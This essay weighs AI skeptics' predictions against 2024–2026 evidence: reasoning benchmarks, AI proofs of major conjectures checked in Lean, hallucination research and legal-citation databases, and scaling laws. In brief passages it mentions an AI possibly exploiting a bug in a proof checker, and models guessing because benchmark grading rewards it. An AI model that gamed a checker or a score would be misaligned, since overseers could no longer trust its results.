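| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

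The last column is the best evidence for the skeptics. Even o1-preview lost more than 18 points. One question about a shopping bill included the irrelevant detail that prices had been 10% lower the year before. The model took 10% off the current prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291, apparently because such a detail usually calls for a calculation in school problems.

The other columns are weaker evidence. GPT-4o's score fell by only a tenth of a point when the names and numbers changed, and o1-preview did slightly better with two extra conditions than with none. Mirzadeh and colleagues also concede that the drop from the original questions to the altered ones is not statistically significant under a test that some researchers prefer. They did not test schoolchildren, so we don't know how many children would have subtracted the small kiwis.

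Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data. They trained one small model further on questions with one extra condition. It got slightly better at those questions but worse at questions with two extra conditions. They concluded that more training data would probably not improve reasoning.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Several of the same researchers then tested reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), using four puzzles that they could make larger one step at a time. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

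To move n disks, the player first moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones onto it. Each additional disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. The method never changes, so a solver who understands it can in principle handle any number of disks.

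The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Around that point, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although they had not reached their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no difference.

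Critics blamed the tests. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the experiments mistook limits on output for limits on reasoning and that some puzzles had no solution. Both objections had some merit. The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a move takes ten tokens, the solution for ten disks fits within that limit, but the solution for fifteen would need about five times as many tokens as the limit allows. In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. This puzzle has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three people.

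In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers of more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They answered that the failures start well below those sizes. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. Models mostly failed the river crossing with three or more pairs, although the three-pair version takes only 11 moves.

Another possible explanation is that small slips add up, but the results do not fit a constant error rate. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 255 moves in only about 8% of attempts, even if it knows the method perfectly. However, a first mistake around move 40 suggests roughly one slip in 40 moves, and at that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Its error rate per move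 rose as the puzzle grew, which is hard to reconcile with a firm grasp of the method.

Familiarity with the puzzle seems to have mattered too. Claude made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but only about four in the river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few larger river crossings because these are rare on the web. That explanation fits Marcus's description of language models as imitators.

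*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends accepting other forms of answer, and a program of a few lines can print the moves for any number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared accepting them to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. Their reply is a fair defense of the experiment, which showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not carry out a long routine by hand. But it gives less support to their suggestion that current approaches may have met "fundamental barriers", because tests of a few models in one year cannot show what further training will achieve.

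### How developers train reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1, o1 and their successors first learn to predict text, like every language model. The second stage, reinforcement learning, works roughly like this:

1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as contest problems with a numerical answer or programming tasks with automatic tests.
2. The model makes many attempts at each problem and writes out its working. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
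3. A program checks the final answer of each attempt.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model so that the text of successful attempts becomes more likely and that of failed attempts less likely.
5. The cycle repeats over a large number of problems.

Suppose a model solves a problem in two of sixteen attempts. Training makes attempts like those two more likely, along with any habits that helped, such as checking a result or starting again after a contradiction. On a similar problem later, the model may succeed in four of sixteen.

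Good worked solutions are scarce and expensive, but this method needs only the final answers. In the first stage, the model learns only to predict text, so it does well by imitating its sources, including their mistakes. In the second stage, it gets no reward for an attempt that reads like an excellent solution but ends in the wrong number. Marcus's description therefore fits the first stage much better than the second.

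At first it was unclear how much the second stage added. On MATH-500, an older set of problems, Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models could match reasoning models if they were given enough attempts to use the same number of tokens. Reasoning models did better on the 2024 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and their lead was larger on the 2025 problems. The researchers could not tell whether the newer problems required more reasoning or had appeared less often in the training data.

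The method can reward a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, and it is harder to use where no program can check the result. Whether it counts as scaling is a separate dispute.

### From contest problems to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems that each require a written proof. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six within the contest's time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models could not have learned the solutions in advance.

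FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, contains much harder problems. When its top level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, according to the technology site QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about a question that, unlike those in benchmarks, nobody could already answer. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the result as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow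 and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, with published counts ranging from 372 to 706. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to approximate well. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years, and her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper horribly written, with citations that were often irrelevant. She also wrote that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code" in place of the two codes that specialists would have expected. A system that could only rearrange familiar arguments would more likely have used one of those two.

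Later that month, AI systems from both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. Under the hypothesis, better methods could reduce the base of this exponential, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially. The AI systems found a method whose steps grow more slowly than that. Computer scientists had based many results on the assumption that no such method exists, so the literature in the training data favored the wrong answer.

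On November 23 the same two companies released proofs of another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. It compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, whose formulas are the same except that the determinant has some minus signs. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows as a fixed power of the grid's size. The proofs show that no fixed power is enough for the permanent. Since the late 1970s, mathematicians had regarded the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

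### The Riemann hypothesis

Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a simple version that treats each whole number x as prime with probability 1/ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm. This predicts about 78,630 primes up to one million. The actual number is 78,498, so the prediction is off by about 130. Under the hypothesis, the error in the count up to any n is never much larger than √n, which is 1,000 when n is one million.

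A computer can confirm this for any number of values of n, but that doesn't prove it for all of them. AI had already proved a weaker version, which limits the error to about n^(7/8), still far above the target of √n.

Claude could not have retrieved a proof, because nobody had published one. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had written a 940-page draft without AI, but it became public only hours after Alpöge's announcement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready. The training data would have contained failed attempts, of which there have been many since 1859. A program that imitated them would produce something that looked like a proof but had a gap in it.

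The proof draws on published mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who told *Quanta Magazine* that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Human mathematicians also build on earlier results. The hard part is choosing the right ones and connecting them so that every step follows, which nobody had managed in 167 years.

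Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check it. For example, to show in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and their sum as 2(a + b). Each step must follow from a definition, an assumption or an earlier theorem, even if it seems obvious. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. Translating published proofs into such a language is one of the tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage.

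Long proofs benefit most from machine checking. Alpöge's is 17 million lines long, and a referee reading one line per second without stopping would need more than six months to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, which guards against a correct proof of something else. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then confirmed each step.

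Checkers can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says discoveries of these bugs spiked that year, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner wrote a new checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and Alpöge's proof passed that checker too. According to Aaronson, nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though mathematicians had retracted several without one.

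### What the mathematician and Lean contributed

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, but said that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge had guided the work over several months. His account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) supports this. He says he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

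So Marcus has a point about this proof, but it does not apply to many of the others. *Quanta* reported that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, and Anthropic says its model found the core of the 3-SAT method with no human input. Expert guidance may have been necessary for the hardest problem of the year, but language models can produce long, correct arguments without it.

Marcus also points to Lean and to Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines that people wrote over several years and has no equivalent in other fields. He deserves credit for predicting in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other subjects, since reasoning models learn best where a program can check the answer. But a checker only rejects bad arguments and doesn't produce good ones. The olympiad proofs were in ordinary language, and only some of the October results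 came with Lean certificates.

He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which was achieved by brute force and led to little else. The comparison understates how general the newer systems are. Deep Blue could only play chess, while language models also write software and answer questions on almost any subject. It is still uncertain whether skill at proofs carries over to messier work, and Williams suggests that models may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

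A skeptic could also suspect that AI companies had publicized whichever famous problems suited their models. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks it was reasonable to ask this about the earlier results but not about the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as the test. Few of them expected an answer soon. The Fields Medalist Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

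The claim that language models cannot produce long, correct reasoning is out of date. Marcus's complaint about reliability partly holds up, because the retracted proofs show that models still make mistakes in long arguments when nothing checks them.

### Whether a correct proof shows thought

On September 11, 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a statement titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies using famous ones as benchmarks. They argued that mathematicians value such problems because solving them has usually required new understanding, and that a solution is only a proxy for that understanding.

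The Riemann proof, two months later, was an extreme case. Alpöge tried to have it written out for human readers, but the text ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so the Lean code does not qualify as one.

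This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, and it explains why many mathematicians were unhappy about a year of extraordinary results. But it has little bearing on whether Claude reasoned. Few people would conclude that someone who wrote a correct proof had not been thinking just because nobody else could follow it.

Bender and Hanna would probably answer that a correct proof is no more evidence of thought than a correct sum. They point out in *The AI Con* that calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, yet nobody believes that they think. The comparison has limits, since engineers built the rules of arithmetic into the calculator and nobody gave Claude a procedure for proving the Riemann hypothesis. But it shows that good output alone doesn't establish thought.

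The answer would weaken their warning that companies sell "AI" as able to do what in fact requires a human. Before 2026, most people would have said that proving a famous conjecture requires a human. If it still counts as such a task, a machine has now done a large share of something that was supposed to need a human. If it no longer counts because a machine has done it, nobody can tell in advance which tasks require a human, and the warning is much less useful to a buyer.

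Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about skeptics who name a feat that would change their minds and then name another once AI has achieved it. The complaint is unfair to Bender and Hanna on this point, because they have always held that there is no communicative intent behind the text a model produces. They never offered a test score as the standard, so no theorem a model proves could refute their claim.

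Mirzadeh and colleagues offer a more definite standard. They define logical reasoning as a process that uses logical steps to reach a novel goal, and they include novelty to rule out memorized solutions. The 3-SAT method and the Riemann proof were both new, and programs have confirmed that every step is valid. One could still object that the valid steps in the output don't reflect what happened inside the model. The answer of 185 kiwis was slight evidence for this, because that particular mistake pointed to a shortcut. But it came from a 2024 model, and a shortcut on one kind of question does not show that a system never reasons.

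Model progress has overtaken the claim that language models do not reason, at least in mathematics and by Mirzadeh and colleagues' definition of reasoning. Bender and Hanna hold that reasoning requires a mind with thoughts and intentions, so their version of the claim cannot be scored until they say what evidence of such a mind would look like.

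## Would language models keep making things up?

Three of the skeptical books attribute hallucination to the way language models work, which would make it hard to remove. An invented answer reads as smoothly as a correct one, and most people who ask a chatbot for a date or a court case have no tool that catches errors the way a proof checker rejects a false theorem.

Narayanan and Kapoor call one passage of *AI Snake Oil* "Automating bullshit". The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true. Narayanan applies the idea to chatbots in New Books Network's *On Bullshit in AI*. On this view, a chatbot learns to produce plausible text, and much of it is true only because true statements tend to be plausible.

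Marcus also blames the design. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *Taming Silicon Valley*, he argues that these systems predict sequences of words and cannot understand the text they generate. One of his examples is ChatGPT telling him that 1 kg of bricks and 2 kg of feathers weigh the same. Bender and Hanna's account in *The AI Con* implies a similar problem with citations. If no intent lies behind the text, the same process produces real and invented references, and only a reader who looks them up can tell which are real.

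These arguments can support two claims: that language models will keep making things up (the persistence claim), and that the rate cannot fall much until developers adopt a different design (the architecture claim). Marcus's dated predictions are about persistence, and Habryka agreed with him that 2024 brought no robust solution. Marcus also claims in his book that larger models of the same kind will not cure the problem, which comes close to the architecture claim if "cure" includes a large reduction.

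### Why models invent facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation of why models make things up. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

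The errors start in the first stage of training, when a model learns which text is likely. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely misspell a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can reliably give one only if the date was in its training data. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because many documents mention it. Another person's may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, so a model is more likely to get it wrong.

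The number of facts that appear only once in a text can be used to estimate how many are missing from it. Alan Turing showed that the chance of the next observation being something new is roughly the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then about 200 of the next 1,000 such statements would concern people the model has no information about. A model that imitates the text faithfully will state birthdays for such people at the same rate, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong because there are 365 to choose from. So if 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made this argument, and Kalai and colleagues later extended it to models that answer questions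 and can reply "I don't know".

They also prove a more general result by comparing writing with judging. Imagine a list in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and someone has to sort them. A language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Apart from two correction terms, which are usually small,

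error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging.

If nothing distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, a judge will be wrong about half the time. The model's statements about those birthdays will then be wrong nearly every time.

Some errors have other causes and are easier to fix. DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, probably in part because it processes the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K instead of single letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and gets the correct answer, one. But reasoning can't recover a birthday that was never in the training data.

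A model that doesn't know an answer should say so, and later training could teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. A model trained to score well will therefore guess, however small the chance of being right.

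The result changes if the test deducts 3 points for a wrong answer. The same guess now earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, so answering "I don't know" scores higher. With this penalty, a guess raises the average score only if its chance of being right is above 75%. A threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t) points, so a 90% threshold requires a penalty of 9 points.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They want test designers to state a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of these benchmarks. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not help much, because developers would still compete on the main benchmarks.

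### Whether the architecture is to blame

This explanation partly supports the skeptics, because it shows that a model that only imitates text will state falsehoods even if its training data has no errors. That is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by bullshit. But the proof does not depend on next-word prediction or the transformer design, so a quite different system fitted to the same text would have the same problem.

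The proof also does not rule out a large reduction in hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. They describe a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates but is of little use. The practical difficulty is to reduce errors without refusing too many questions that the model could have answered.

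*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews other explanations. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. This supports the claim that hallucination will persist, but it doesn't establish how often models make errors on the questions people actually ask. Another explanation is that models are trained on human ratings, and raters prefer answers that agree with them. The paper also cites evidence that larger models can usefully estimate their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true/false questions. Such models could learn when to decline to answer.

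### Error rates without search

A test can measure how much models make things up if it penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced such a test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. It consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, which models must answer from memory. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

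| Results as of | Highest net score | Highest share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Slightly above 0 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | – |
| April 2026 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) |
| September 2026 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| November 2026, version 1.1 | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* omits questions that had become too easy. That change lowered most models' scores, so it cannot explain the new record.

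The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, including those it declined. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11% and net score of 54 mean that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and less than 5% wrongly, and mostly declined the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly (68%), but its net score of 46 means that it also answered more wrongly (about 22%).

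A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is good, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer almost every question. In September, the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Leaving aside partly correct answers, about 93% of the answers Carbon gave were right. If it had declined questions at random, it would have needed to know the answers to about 93% of all the questions to do that well, and no model on the test got more than 68% right. So Carbon must have been fairly good at telling what it knew from what it didn't, which counts against the claim that chatbots are indifferent to truth. The bullshit claim partly holds up, because it fits a model that has only learned to imitate text but not one that has also learned when to decline.

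OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra also show a decline, though they are less reliable. The launch announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on the same day, and later changed them again. Either of the first two pairs implies a reduction of about two-thirds or more, but the revisions give outsiders little reason to rely on the exact numbers.

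Monperrus (2026), a computer scientist, ran a larger version of the test about Kalai's birthday by asking 29 models about his own biography, where he could recognize any mistake. Several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, invented nothing. But the test covered only one person, and models may do worse on people who have less written about them online.

### Answers with search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. This ought to help with rare facts, because the model can read a page instead of guessing. But the model may choose an unsuitable page or misreport a good one. *A new book tackles AI hype*, a review in Science News, describes this problem arising during the reviewer's work on an article about the solar system. She searched Google for oceans that are not made of water, and its AI summary suggested Enceladus, a moon of Saturn with a sea of salt water.

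Specialized legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering have also hallucinated. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that they did so in 17% to 33% of cases.

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC carried out one of the largest studies of how AI assistants answer questions about the news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers from leading assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

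The 45% is not a hallucination rate, because it includes answers with missing or unsuitable sources, which may still be true. One trade article nevertheless carried the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The 20% is not a hallucination rate either, because it includes outdated information.

The EBU and BBC report that the share of answers about BBC content with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results, so these figures describe assistants that are more than a year old.

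Later tests suggest that the remaining errors depend on the type of question. In August 2026, National Public Radio and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). AI summaries above search results did worse. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories by leaving out context.

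Facts that change are another weak point. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact followed five leading models for ten weeks and found persistent failures on time-sensitive civic facts, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. Such errors can come from outdated information rather than invention, and a model that lacks the newer information has no basis for declining to answer.

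### Invented citations in courts and journals

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has kept *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about hallucinated material, since April 2025. An early and famous entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. Lawyers for a passenger suing the airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined two of the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

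Such cases then became common. The database held 116 on May 25, 2025 (Willison, 2025) and about 712 by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 on November 23, 2026. Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

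The total can only grow, so the number of new cases per quarter is more informative. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. He told her he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

Part of the decline may disappear as more decisions are added to the database. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases for earlier years. The database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin has apparently added more than 200 older cases since then. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise similarly. The database also includes only cases in which a court addressed the matter, so it misses any invented citation that nobody noticed.

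Growing use of AI makes the decline more impressive. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If lawyers and litigants use these tools more and courts see fewer invented cases, the rate per use must have fallen faster than the total. Better models may not be the only reason, since lawyers who have read about the fines may also check more carefully.

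There seems to be no such decline in Britain. The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by September 3 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, Lee, 2026) and 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee, 2026). In November, *The Guardian* reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). An invented case can therefore reach a court even if the lawyer never used a chatbot.

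Scientific papers contain far more invented references than court filings. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. They were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. Scientific papers usually have no equivalent of the opposing side in a court case, which has a strong motive to look up every citation.

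### Small error rates and long documents

A developer can correctly report a large fall in hallucinations while a skeptic still finds one in nearly every long report. Suppose a model gets each factual claim wrong 1% of the time, and its errors are independent. A report with 100 claims then has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one error. To bring that down to 5%, the model could get only about one claim in 2,000 wrong.

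A model that misreads one source may repeat the mistake throughout a report, so real errors are not independent. For the same overall error rate, some reports will therefore have more errors and more reports will have none. How much an error matters also depends on the subject, since a wrong drug dose can do more damage than many wrong birthdays.

Lower error rates could increase the harm if they make people careless. Suppose a model gets 10% of its claims wrong and its users, who know this, check nine claims out of ten. If checking catches every error, the errors they miss make up 1% of claims. A better model gets only 2% wrong, but its users check just one claim in five, so the errors they miss rise to 1.6% of claims.

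Checking does seem to be rare. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. But this figure comes from one point in time, so it does not establish that people check less as models improve. Showing that would require measuring how often similar users check before and after an improvement, which neither Charlotin's database nor the EBU and BBC study was set up to do. Cases in Charlotin's database fell while models improved, so they give no sign that the harm has grown, but courts check citations more thoroughly than most readers do.

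The prediction that language models would keep making things up has held. Every model with a high score on AA-Omniscience still gives some wrong answers, and invented legal cases still reach courts. Marcus is also right so far that larger models have not cured the problem, if a cure means eliminating it.

Model progress has overtaken the architecture claim for questions that models answer from memory. On the same version of the same test, the best net score rose from slightly above 0 to 44 in ten months, and the top models were still neural networks trained on text. The test excludes search, so this improvement did not come from the search engines and other conventional software that Marcus could credit for part of today's chatbots' accuracy. For news answers with search, the fall from 51% to 37% shows some progress, but the latest figure is for assistants from 2025, and the drop is too small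 to settle the matter.

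## Would progress from larger models run out?

Marcus's doubts about hallucinations are part of a broader argument that making language models larger would stop producing worthwhile gains. He made it in a March 2022 essay for the science magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. GPT-3 was then almost two years old, and many researchers expected a much larger network of the same kind to be far more capable. Marcus answered that this expectation relied on a past trend that might not last, and that greater size had improved some qualities of the models but not comprehension. He suspected that the gains were already shrinking and recommended combining neural networks with explicit rules.

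In *Taming Silicon Valley*, Gary Marcus argued that larger models would not fix AI's unreliability. Narayanan and Kapoor were more careful. In *AI Snake Oil*, they describe the history of computing as a ladder, on which each rung lets people automate a wider range of tasks with less effort. They say nobody knows whether today's methods lead to the next rung. In December 2024, they and Benedikt Ströbl wrote in "Is AI progress slowing down?" that it was premature to declare model scaling dead.

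A "wall" could mean any of three things:

- Diminishing returns: each increase in scale improves a model less than the last one did.
- Scale alone is not enough: larger models will not reach human-level AI without other new ideas.
- A stall: AI progress as a whole will come close to a stop.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that his essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, which is the claim that scale alone is not enough. The title suggests a stall in progress, and many of his critics have read the essay that way.

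### The Chinchilla formula

Researchers measure the effect of scale by a model's loss, which shows how badly it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The value for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it after the first three words. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over a large sample of text.

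A few weeks after Marcus's essay, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because the next word is not always predictable. The constants A and B set the size of the other two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast those terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. The formula is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

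Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the parameter term by 10^−0.34, which reduces it to about 46% of its original value. A second tenfold increase reduces it to about 21%. The first increase therefore removes 54% of the original term, and the second removes only 25%. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and two hypothetical larger models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
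|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each row needs about a hundred times as much as the row above. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by 0.06.

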